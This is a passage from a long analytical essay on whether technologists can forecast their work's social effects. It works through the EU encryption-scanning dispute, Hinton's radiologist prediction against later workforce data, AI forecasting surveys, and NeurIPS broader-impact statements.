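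The Manhattan district attorney's office reported in November 2015 that in about a year it had been unable to open 111 iPhones for which it had warrants, in cases that included murder and the sexual abuse of a child. National figures gave less support to the claim that investigators were "going dark". American courts authorised 3,554 wiretaps in 2014, and investigators reported meeting encryption in 25 of them and being unable to get past it in four. Officials reasonably replied that agents don't apply for a wiretap they know will be useless. The FBI later said that it had failed to get into about 7,800 devices in one year, but in 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Officials had better access to the facts about crime than cryptographers did, but their forecasts weren't reliable either.

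In October 2015 the Obama administration decided not to ask Congress for a law requiring access to encrypted messages. A few months later the FBI took Apple to court to make it help unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI dropped the case when another company sold it a way to unlock the phone.

### Impossible or unwise?

The day after *Keys Under Doormats* appeared, Comey told the Senate that many good people had said the problem was too hard, but "I'm not sure they've really tried." Many officials have made the same charge since, and it deserves a serious answer. Engineers regularly do things that other engineers have called impossible. Many cryptographers also dislike government surveillance, and politicians have no independent way to tell whether "it can't be done" is a technical finding or what the cryptographers want to be true. If it is only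 what they want to be true, they are practising what Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy, and elected officials lose the chance to weigh the options.

Taken literally, the claim that nobody can build exceptional access is false. The NSA built it in 1993, and many employers keep spare keys to their staff's encrypted files. Cryptographers can defend the narrower claim that nobody knows how to build it without adding some risk for everyone who uses the system. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how large it is, how much crime the access would prevent, and how much one cares about each. Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, made the opposite mistake in 2017 when he said that the laws of mathematics were commendable but that only the law of Australia applied in Australia. The risk would remain even if a parliament ordered companies to accept it.

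Some technologists have tried to design access that keeps the risk small.

- Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft who had sat on the 1996 committee, proposed a scheme for locked phones in 2018. The phone would store its own passcode in a form that only the manufacturer could unlock. Police with a warrant and the phone in their hands would send this to the manufacturer and get the passcode back, and the phone would then freeze permanently so that nobody could alter the evidence. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and one of the fifteen authors, replied that companies use their update keys rarely, while staff would need this one many times a day. Eran Tromer of Columbia University found that a criminal could plant a fake phone that asked for another phone's passcode, and so trick the police into unlocking somebody else's device.
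- Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested in 2018 that a company could silently add a police officer to a group chat. The encryption would stay intact, since the officer would simply be one more recipient. In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and individual experts answered that the app would have to hide the newcomer, and users could then never be sure who was in any conversation.
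- Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its storage service. The phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each picture and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple could see nothing until about thirty pictures in one account matched, and it put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. Dan Boneh, a leading Stanford cryptographer, helped to design the matching method.

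Apple's method is called client-side scanning, because the check runs on the user's own device. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint. *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), written by a group that included most of the *Keys Under Doormats* researchers, argued that scanning on every phone was mass surveillance even if the encryption survived. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University gave the most useful reply, because they had built a similar system that worked. They warned against using it because a government could swap in a list of banned political pictures and users would never know. A parliament can weigh their claim that such a system is possible and dangerous. Apple dropped its plan in December 2022, but Levy and Robinson wrote that year that they saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

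### The European Union's proposal to scan messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control", against child sexual abuse online. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, writes that the original draft included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part, but member states' governments argued about it for years.

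Child-protection bodies had a strong case. According to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with reports from online companies. Most abused children can't report the crime, so a picture may be the only sign of it. Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* explains that so many people receive the images that the police cannot target them all, so ordinary surveillance of suspects may not help. The Commission says that reports of newly made abuse material have risen more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI, and that reports of grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them, have risen twelvefold (CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images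 and gets them taken down, says that the technology for matching known images is effective and protects privacy.

The US national clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation counted about 36 million in 2023 and, after adjusting for a change in how companies bundle them, about 29 million in 2024. These figures show that scanning produces many leads, but they are weaker evidence of how much crime would go undetected if more services encrypted their messages. Meta began encrypting Facebook messages by default in December 2023, which may explain part of the fall, but nobody knows how many children the missing reports would have helped.

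By the summer of 2025 EU governments were considering a draft that limited compulsory scanning to images and web links. In September nearly 500 scientists from 34 countries, among them the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, signed an open letter against it (Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*). By October more than 780 had signed.

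The scientists' best-supported claim was that scanning on the device undermines end-to-end encryption's guarantee that only the sender and the recipient can see a message. A scanner that reports some messages to somebody else breaks that guarantee. They also wrote that small changes to a picture can fool the best detectors, a claim anyone can test.

The scientists' argument about errors is much stronger against programs that look for new abuse images than against those that match known ones. They wrote that it was "simply not feasible" to detect known and new images among hundreds of millions of users with "an acceptable level of accuracy", a sentence Muffett reprints in *it is simply not feasible to perform detection*. Suppose that people send a billion pictures a day and 10,000 of them show abuse. If a program that looks for new images catches nine in ten of them and wrongly flags one innocent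 picture in a thousand, it would raise 9,000 correct alerts and about a million false ones. A program that only matches known images, and is wrong once in a billion, would raise about one false alert a day. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two methods is real. What counts as "acceptable" also depends on values, since a parent whose child appears in the pictures and a father whose holiday photos end up with the police may accept very different error rates.

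In *'Danger to Democracy'*, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, cites an "error rate of 48%" that he attributes to Germany's federal police for 2024. The figure is real, but it counts reports that described nothing criminal under German law. A company can identify a picture correctly and still report something that is legal in Germany, so the figure is better evidence of wasted police time than of faulty scanners. Breyer also called the letter the "unanimous advice of experts", but Levy and Robinson's disagreement is enough to disprove that.

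The signatories moved further from their own field by recommending education about online safety and consent, better hotlines for victims and faster removal of illegal material. Help Net Security calls these measures proven. Cryptographers have no special knowledge of whether school lessons prevent abuse, though the measures may well be good ideas and many child-protection workers want them too. The measures also don't compete with scanning unless money or attention is short. A smaller letter from 18 academics in November 2025 showed the same shift. They welcomed the governments' decision to drop compulsory scanning, warned that AI was too inaccurate to judge text messages, and concluded that scanning on devices had "no proven benefit". Given the evidence about company reports, that conclusion is too strong if it covers scanning in general, but nobody had shown a benefit from scanning on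 people's own devices.

The cryptographers Aranha and Melissaris (2025) were more cautious. They described client-side scanning as a case of "undone science", in which researchers have underexplored questions about both feasibility and rights. Their description fits equally poorly with the certainty of the open letters and the officials' hopes.

Officials sometimes asked for a technical answer that would spare them a choice between access and security. The European Commission set up an expert group to find options for lawful access to encrypted data "without undermining cybersecurity". At a gathering of security engineers, someone described this, to much applause, as a plan for "a square that is also round" (CERT.at (2025)). The digital-rights group EFF declared that no lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages preserves security and privacy. If "preserves" means no loss at all, EFF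 is right, and the Commission had set its experts an impossible task. If some loss is tolerable, someone has to decide how much, and neither the Commission's brief nor EFF's statement specifies an amount.

The governments agreed in November 2025 that scanning should be voluntary for companies. TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025) suggested that the letter of the 18 had influenced them when they postponed a decision that month, but the leaked cable it cited attributed the delay to the lack of a majority. Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the Commission, the Parliament and the governments had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. The cryptographers had therefore won, for the time being, on the point they knew most about, helped by the governments' own lawyers,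 who had long held that searching everyone's private messages without suspicion was illegal.

In July 2026, when the governments renewed the temporary rules that let companies scan unencrypted messages, France complained that the exclusion of encrypted messages was very broad and pre-empted the findings of the expert group, which were due in November (Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026)). The earlier rules had lapsed on 3 April. The largest group in the Parliament, the centre-right EPP Group, said that this had created an unprecedented "blind spot", but Meister reports that some big companies kept scanning anyway, so the lapse does not show what happens when scanning stops.

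By late 2026, the remaining dispute was mostly outside cryptography. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be allowed to look for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament's negotiators wanted searches only for known images and only among specific suspects, with a judge's approval. According to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), nearly 600 scientists then published another letter against indiscriminate scanning. Those who study detection software could still speak as experts about false alarms, but they had no more authority than other citizens on whether a company may search the messages of people whom nobody suspects.

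BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch* reported on 9 December 2026 that a seventh round of talks had ended without agreement. The temporary rules let companies keep scanning unencrypted messages until April 2028.

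## Predictions about radiologists and other jobs

Forecasts about jobs are a good test of the non-transfer argument, which holds that building a technology gives people no special skill in judging its social effects. Hospitals and governments count workers and record what they earn, so these forecasts are easier to check than many in the encryption dispute, where nobody can count the crimes that the police would have solved with more access.

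In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton spoke about radiologists at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, was a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on many examples. MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near?* quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was "just completely obvious that within 5 years deep learning is going to do better ...". He allowed that "it might be ten years", but thought there were plenty of radiologists already.

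Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers shared the stage with Hinton and neither objected. He argues that Hinton had the expertise to predict that software would take over diagnosis, but that his advice to stop training doctors also depended on many things outside that expertise. Gans admits he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it.

### What happened to radiologists

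Even Hinton's longer deadline has now passed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites a lower estimate of about 10% over the past ten years. He also reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and that in May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) reported in June that the shortage was smaller and more local than people had believed, but the country clearly has no surplus of radiologists.

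The numbers of scans and radiologists are both rising in Britain. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department answered, counted the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, 4.3% more than a year earlier. Complex scans in England rose by 9%. The college, which wants the government to pay for more training places, says the country has 32% fewer consultants than safe care requires. That shortfall is not a count of vacant jobs, and 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025, so hospitals can need more radiologists and still not hire them.

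Three-quarters of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, and roughly half of American radiologists use it in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. But nearly three-quarters of the British departments that used AI to help interpret images said it had made no difference to their workload.

Stopping training would have done lasting damage. British radiologists spend almost six years in specialist training. If a country had accepted no trainees after 2016, the last of those already in training would have qualified in about 2022, and nobody would have replaced the radiologists who left after that. If 2.5% left each year, the American rate in 2022, the country would have lost about 10% of them by 2026 while the number of scans kept rising. No country tried this, but some students acted on the forecast. A young doctor writing in The New Republic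 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, writes that American medical students came to see radiology as too risky, but that nearly twice as many chose it in 2024 as in 2020.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expected AI and a radiologist to interpret most scans together.

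Hinton's narrower claim was also premature. In 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most programs look for one finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. A radiologist described a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Hinton understood neural networks very well, but his forecast also depended on how varied hospital scans are, just as the forecast about Cumbrian sheep depended on the soil. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI specialist, told Wachter that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

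### Automating a task and removing a job

Hinton predicted that software would take over one task and treated this as the end of the job. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and carrying out procedures. British consultant radiologists spend 48% of their time reading and reporting on scans, though they have a trainee with them for about a third of that time.

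Suppose a hospital's radiologists spend a third of their time reading scans, and AI halves that time. In a 60-hour week, 20 hours of reading become 10, so the same work takes 50 hours and the same staff can do 20% more work. If demand then grows by 25%, the hospital needs 1.25 ÷ 1.2 times as many radiologists, or about 4% more. Other assumptions give different results.

| Share of time spent reading scans | Effect of AI on reading time | Growth in demand | Change in radiologists needed |
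|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Halved | None | −17% |
| One third | Halved | 25% | +4% |
| 48% | Halved | 25% | −5% |
| One third | Cut to zero | 25% | −17% |
| 48% | None | 25% | +25% |

Demand for complex scans in British departments grew by 5.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, or 33% in all. If AI had halved the time consultant radiologists spend on reports, and the rest of their work had grown in step with the scans, Britain would still have needed about 1% more of them in 2025 than in 2020. Someone could therefore be right about the software and still not know whether hospitals would need more radiologists or fewer.

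Reading scans faster may also increase demand for them, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. American hospitals made the same change, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60%. Doctors began to order whole-body scans they had once reserved for exceptional cases. Scanners also got faster in those years, so digital images explain only part of the rise.

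AI doesn't always save radiologists time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says programs that flag possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check for false flags. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that AI most often reduces departments' workload when they use it to draft reports, but only 11% of departments do so, and a quarter of those say it helps.

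Approval, insurance and payment rules hold back even accurate software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, sets a much higher bar for programs that work without a doctor than for programs that assist one, because a hidden flaw could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. MedScout, a company that sells data on the medical market, found that payment determines which imaging tools spread, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026).

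Payment can also spread a tool that doesn't work. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists an extra $7 for each mammogram they read using early computer-aided detection software, and by 2010 they were using such software on about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those with the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancers. Medicare ended the bonus in 2018.

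Hinton may still be right that AI will reduce the need for radiologists. Wachter describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI checked the images first and sent only suspicious ones to two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 20% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The reduction would be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, and other hospital leaders blame regulation for the delay. Most of the evidence against Hinton also comes from programs that look for one disease at a time, while newer general-purpose models can consider a scan, a patient's history and earlier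 reports together. Wachter expects that hospitals will eventually need fewer radiologists, or the same number for many more scans, but only after several decades.

Gans argues that if even radiologists are thriving, people should worry less that AI will displace workers elsewhere. This is too optimistic, because radiologists have a licence, payment rules that require their signature, and patients who need more scans every year. Few other workers have all three. At Facebook, machines already make 94% of decisions about which posts to remove.

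### Are other forecasters better?

Hinton's mistake doesn't show that anyone else would have done better. From the 1980s until 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than well-informed people from other fields. Forecasters who explained everything by one big idea did worst, especially in long-range forecasts about their own subject.

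Tetlock's results support the conclusion of the non-transfer argument but weaken the advice to leave social forecasts to social scientists. A hospital that asked a political scientist in 2016 instead of listening to Hinton might have received an equally bad forecast. Tetlock later found some skilled forecasters in a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. The best 2% of his volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, kept their lead from year to year. But most of their questions had answers within about a year, so their record is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050.

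AI researchers give inconsistent answers about the distant future. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Slow adoption by customers or regulators cannot explain the 69-year gap, because the researchers were asked what machines would be able to do. They may have found it easier to imagine software doing a single task than replacing a whole occupation, such as doctors.

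The same survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT appeared, had put the date for tasks at 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the 2023 survey for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and says that its questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are.

Outsiders have often predicted AI's capabilities less accurately than AI researchers have. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems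 by June 2022. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they had predicted about 13% and the best system scored 50%.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups' estimates were far too low, though the specialists' were closer.

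By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. In April and May the institute asked both groups when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are decades later than many AI company leaders expect, and nobody can check them yet.

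In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares its staff's views on AI with the American public's. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it would improve. The staff see new models before the public does, and people close to the research have underestimated recent progress less than outsiders have. But the staff also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many of them would gain financially if investors expected it too.

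Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change, and much less because they know different technical facts. They cite Hinton, who has partly attributed his fear of an AI takeover to being "mildly depressed". Technical knowledge still helps with forecasts for the next few years, as the mathematics results suggest, but much less with predicting what societies will do over several decades.

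The most useful forecasts about jobs have come from people who checked what workers do. In their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), Gans and two fellow economists examined Hinton's claim and identified five roles that people would keep in medical imaging for at least the short and medium term, including choosing the image and deciding when to overrule the software. They did not claim to know how many radiologists hospitals would need. Ballantyne advises experts to learn another field before judging it, as Gans and his co-authors did.

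Detailed knowledge of tasks also changes estimates for whole economies. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They based this on 70 occupations that they and other machine-learning researchers had classified as automatable or not. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used data on what individual workers do, which differs a lot within an occupation, and put the figure at 9%. Both estimates concerned what machines could do, so low American unemployment since then does not show which is more accurate.

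### The warnings about entry-level jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that by 2026 Amodei was also saying that AI might transform and expand some kinds of work. His position helps him forecast what AI will be able to do, but his warning also depends on how quickly employers will reorganise and whether they will find new work for beginners. It is broader than Hinton's prediction about radiologists, covering thousands of occupations with different tasks, rules and customers.

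So far the effects are much smaller than Amodei warned, though they appear mostly where he expected them. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Because the gap compares two groups, it also widens if employers hire more young people in less exposed work, so it doesn't mean that AI has taken 19% of the exposed group's jobs.

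Studies from other countries disagree about why youth hiring has fallen. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young French workers had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no visible fall in total employment. In Canada, government statisticians found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (reported by Head Topics (2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Interest rates and a weaker economy could explain a general fall in hiring, but not a steeper fall in exposed jobs.

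Companies' own explanations are poor evidence too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American employers blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. A firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about AI than falling sales. Another may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, and a count of layoffs would not include those jobs.

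Radiology, which Amodei's sharpest critics sometimes cite, is weaker evidence against his warning than they think, because radiologists are senior doctors and his warning was about beginners. Jones (2026) suggests in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI may be closing off entry to occupations by taking over the routine work on which people used to learn. The article doesn't test this idea, because its evidence is a shortage of the radiologic technologists who operate scanners in the San Francisco area. If the idea is right, employment figures would look healthy for years while fewer young people gained the experience to replace those who retire.

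A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will graduate in 2030, at the end of the five years in Amodei's prediction. Governments that wait until then for better evidence will be too late to help that student train or choose a different course. If they act now on the advice of AI companies, they may push people away from fields that will still need workers, as some medical students turned away from radiology. Economists can estimate how likely each mistake is, and AI researchers can say what the next models will probably do. But voters should decide how much public money to spend on protecting young workers from a loss that may never come.

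## Asking AI researchers to state the social effects of their work

Hinton and Amodei volunteered their predictions about jobs. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest meetings in AI research, required anyone who submitted a paper to describe how the work might affect society, for better and for worse. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so the rule became an unplanned test of whether technologists can forecast the social effects of their work when asked.

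### "Engineers are not philosophers"

The organisers took up an idea from twelve members of a group for younger computer scientists in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional body. Their essay *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first posted in March 2018, argued that computer scientists wrote about the benefits of their work and almost never about the harm. They wanted peer reviewers, who judge papers before publication, to require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative" and to support what they wrote with evidence, including work from outside computing. For example, a researcher who invented a device that lets disabled people do something without a helper would also have to discuss the helpers' jobs and the companionship that users might lose.

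Hecht and his colleagues thought that funders should be very critical of proposals likely to do more harm than good, and that universities should consider researchers' choice of projects when hiring and promoting them. They did not want conferences to reject harmful papers.

The proposal set off a long, combative discussion among programmers on the forum Hacker News, according to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*. One commenter made the non-transfer argument, writing that "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role" because they did not have the tools for it. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows a person from one camera to the next, told Axios that bad people can always misuse new technology and that researchers cannot control them.

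Hecht and his colleagues answered the commenter well by pointing out that researchers already predict social effects when they justify papers and grant applications by the good their work will do. If engineers lack the tools to forecast harm, they can't forecast benefits either and should stop promising them.

Their claim that many harms are easy to foresee is weaker. They wrote that it had been "obvious many years ago" that driverless cars could severely disrupt the job market, and Hinton had used the same word about radiologists. They also pointed out that the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, visiting technology companies, had noticed dangers the inventors had never considered, and concluded that "if Kumail Nanjiani can do this, so can we". But Nanjiani had only noticed that certain harms were possible, and judging how likely or large they are takes much more evidence.

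ACM later disbanded the group, as Matthews, in *Embracing Critical Voices*, noted with regret. By then NeurIPS had tried its idea.

### What authors wrote in 2020

The NeurIPS rule was lenient. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that a statement was not applicable, and statements did not count towards the page limit. The organisers promised not to reject a paper because of its statement alone. They also appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, to whom ordinary reviewers could refer troubling papers (Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021)).

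In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference published. The statements averaged 169 words. The researchers read the 361 shortest by hand and judged that 185 authors or teams, 10% of the total, had in effect opted out.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
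| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Researchers whose work was closer to practical use wrote more, as one would hope. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the organisers had excused them. But statements in papers on computer vision, the field that includes face recognition and Zheng's tracking software, averaged 166 words, compared with 265 in papers on health.

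To see whether authors favoured positive effects, Ashurst and her colleagues counted words like "positive", which appeared 4.6 times in the average statement, and words like "negative", which appeared 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, since an author who mentions a medical use probably means it as a benefit without saying so. The count therefore probably understates how much authors dwelt on benefits.

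Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme. Ashurst and colleagues report that 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. Only 10% discussed the environment and 6% discussed work, although automation's effect on employment was among the first harms that Hecht and his colleagues had listed. Some authors wrote that their work had no negative effects, and others described only its effects on their own technical field. Authors seem to have written mostly about harms they already knew how to measure, since machine-learning researchers study bias, robustness and privacy with their own methods, whereas the effect on jobs is a question for economists.

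*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers about writing broader impact statements, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. Most of the 37 had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 31 had worked on it only with their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had ignored it. Some respondents said they did not feel qualified to address the impact of their own work, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the thinking had been worthwhile. When asked what would have helped most, 92% said examples of good statements. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong feelings about the requirement were probably more likely to answer. The 37 authors are also a tiny fraction of those who submitted.

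### From a statement to a checklist

The organisers dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, and they could answer yes, no or not applicable. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised to nine pages to make room for it. They also gave themselves the power to reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

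Most authors then stopped writing about the subject. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 (32.9%). They checked a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no missed discussions. That sample is too small to rule out missed discussions in a fifth of the 1,566, which would raise the total to nearly half, still far below the 90% who had written something the year before.

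Liu and his colleagues read 231 of the 2021 discussions closely.

- In 84 of them, authors wrote about benefits, although the organisers had asked only about harm.
- In 33, authors blamed malicious users, such as people who make deepfakes.
- In 26, authors proposed a way to reduce the harm, and in five more they had put one into practice.
- In 41, authors warned against using their method for certain tasks or outside certain conditions.

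Liu and his colleagues interpret the warnings in the last group as a sign that authors feel they have no control over how people use their work. Some of these warnings are vague, but others are among the most useful things a technologist can write. One was that a method for cleaning up noisy images might fail when nobody knows the noise pattern beforehand. Farmers in Cumbria needed a warning of this kind in 1986, when the government's forecast was accurate only for clay soils.

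The ethics reviewers had some success. Liu and his colleagues examined 96 of their reviews of 50 papers and found that authors who replied to suggestions always accepted at least some of them. One team agreed to replace a collection of images that its creators had withdrawn, saying it had used the collection only because an earlier paper had. The conference had accepted most of these papers, and reviews of another 215 that it rejected are not public, so the sample may leave out the authors who disagreed most.

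Checklists and short statements are now routine at the main AI conferences. NeurIPS (2026) requires a checklist but no separate section on impact, and answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection. It advises authors who improve image generators to mention deepfakes, but excuses those who develop a general method for training neural networks. Its code of ethics also bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the leading language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. The International Conference on Machine Learning chose to require a statement, but in 2024 it also offered authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work had many potential consequences for society, none of which they felt they needed to highlight. Hecht and his colleagues had expected authors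 to copy such boilerplate from one another, but had not expected a conference to supply it.

### Promises that nobody checks

The checklist is mainly about harm. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that researchers should also have to defend the benefits they promise. It calls statements about a method's usefulness or value to society "social claims", and says that researchers usually support them only with test scores. One of its examples is a 2014 paper that tested a face-recognition system on a standard collection of photographs and described it as "closely approaching human-level performance". In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a still from a shop's security camera.

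The Detroit police used different software, so the 2014 paper did not cause the arrest. Kou, Calacci and Lin acknowledge that they have not traced particular harms to particular claims, and they do not count how often researchers' promises fail. They argue from incentives, since researchers gain money and attention from a promise, while the people harmed when it fails have no way to hold the researchers to account.

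Kou and colleagues reject the easy remedy of deleting the promises because readers and funders would assume the benefits anyway. They are probably right about funders, but deletion would at least stop researchers from citing promises in earlier papers as if they were evidence, which Kou and colleagues also complain about. They want machine-learning researchers to be able to explain how well a method would serve its stated purpose under real conditions, without having to become social scientists. That is closer to the researchers' own field than predicting what society will do with the method.

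### The University College London survey

Impact statements record what researchers write when a conference requires them to. O'Donovan and colleagues, the University College London team that criticised earlier surveys for asking researchers to make forecasts, instead asked researchers what worried them. They published the results in March 2026 but collected the answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, before most of the recent progress in AI.

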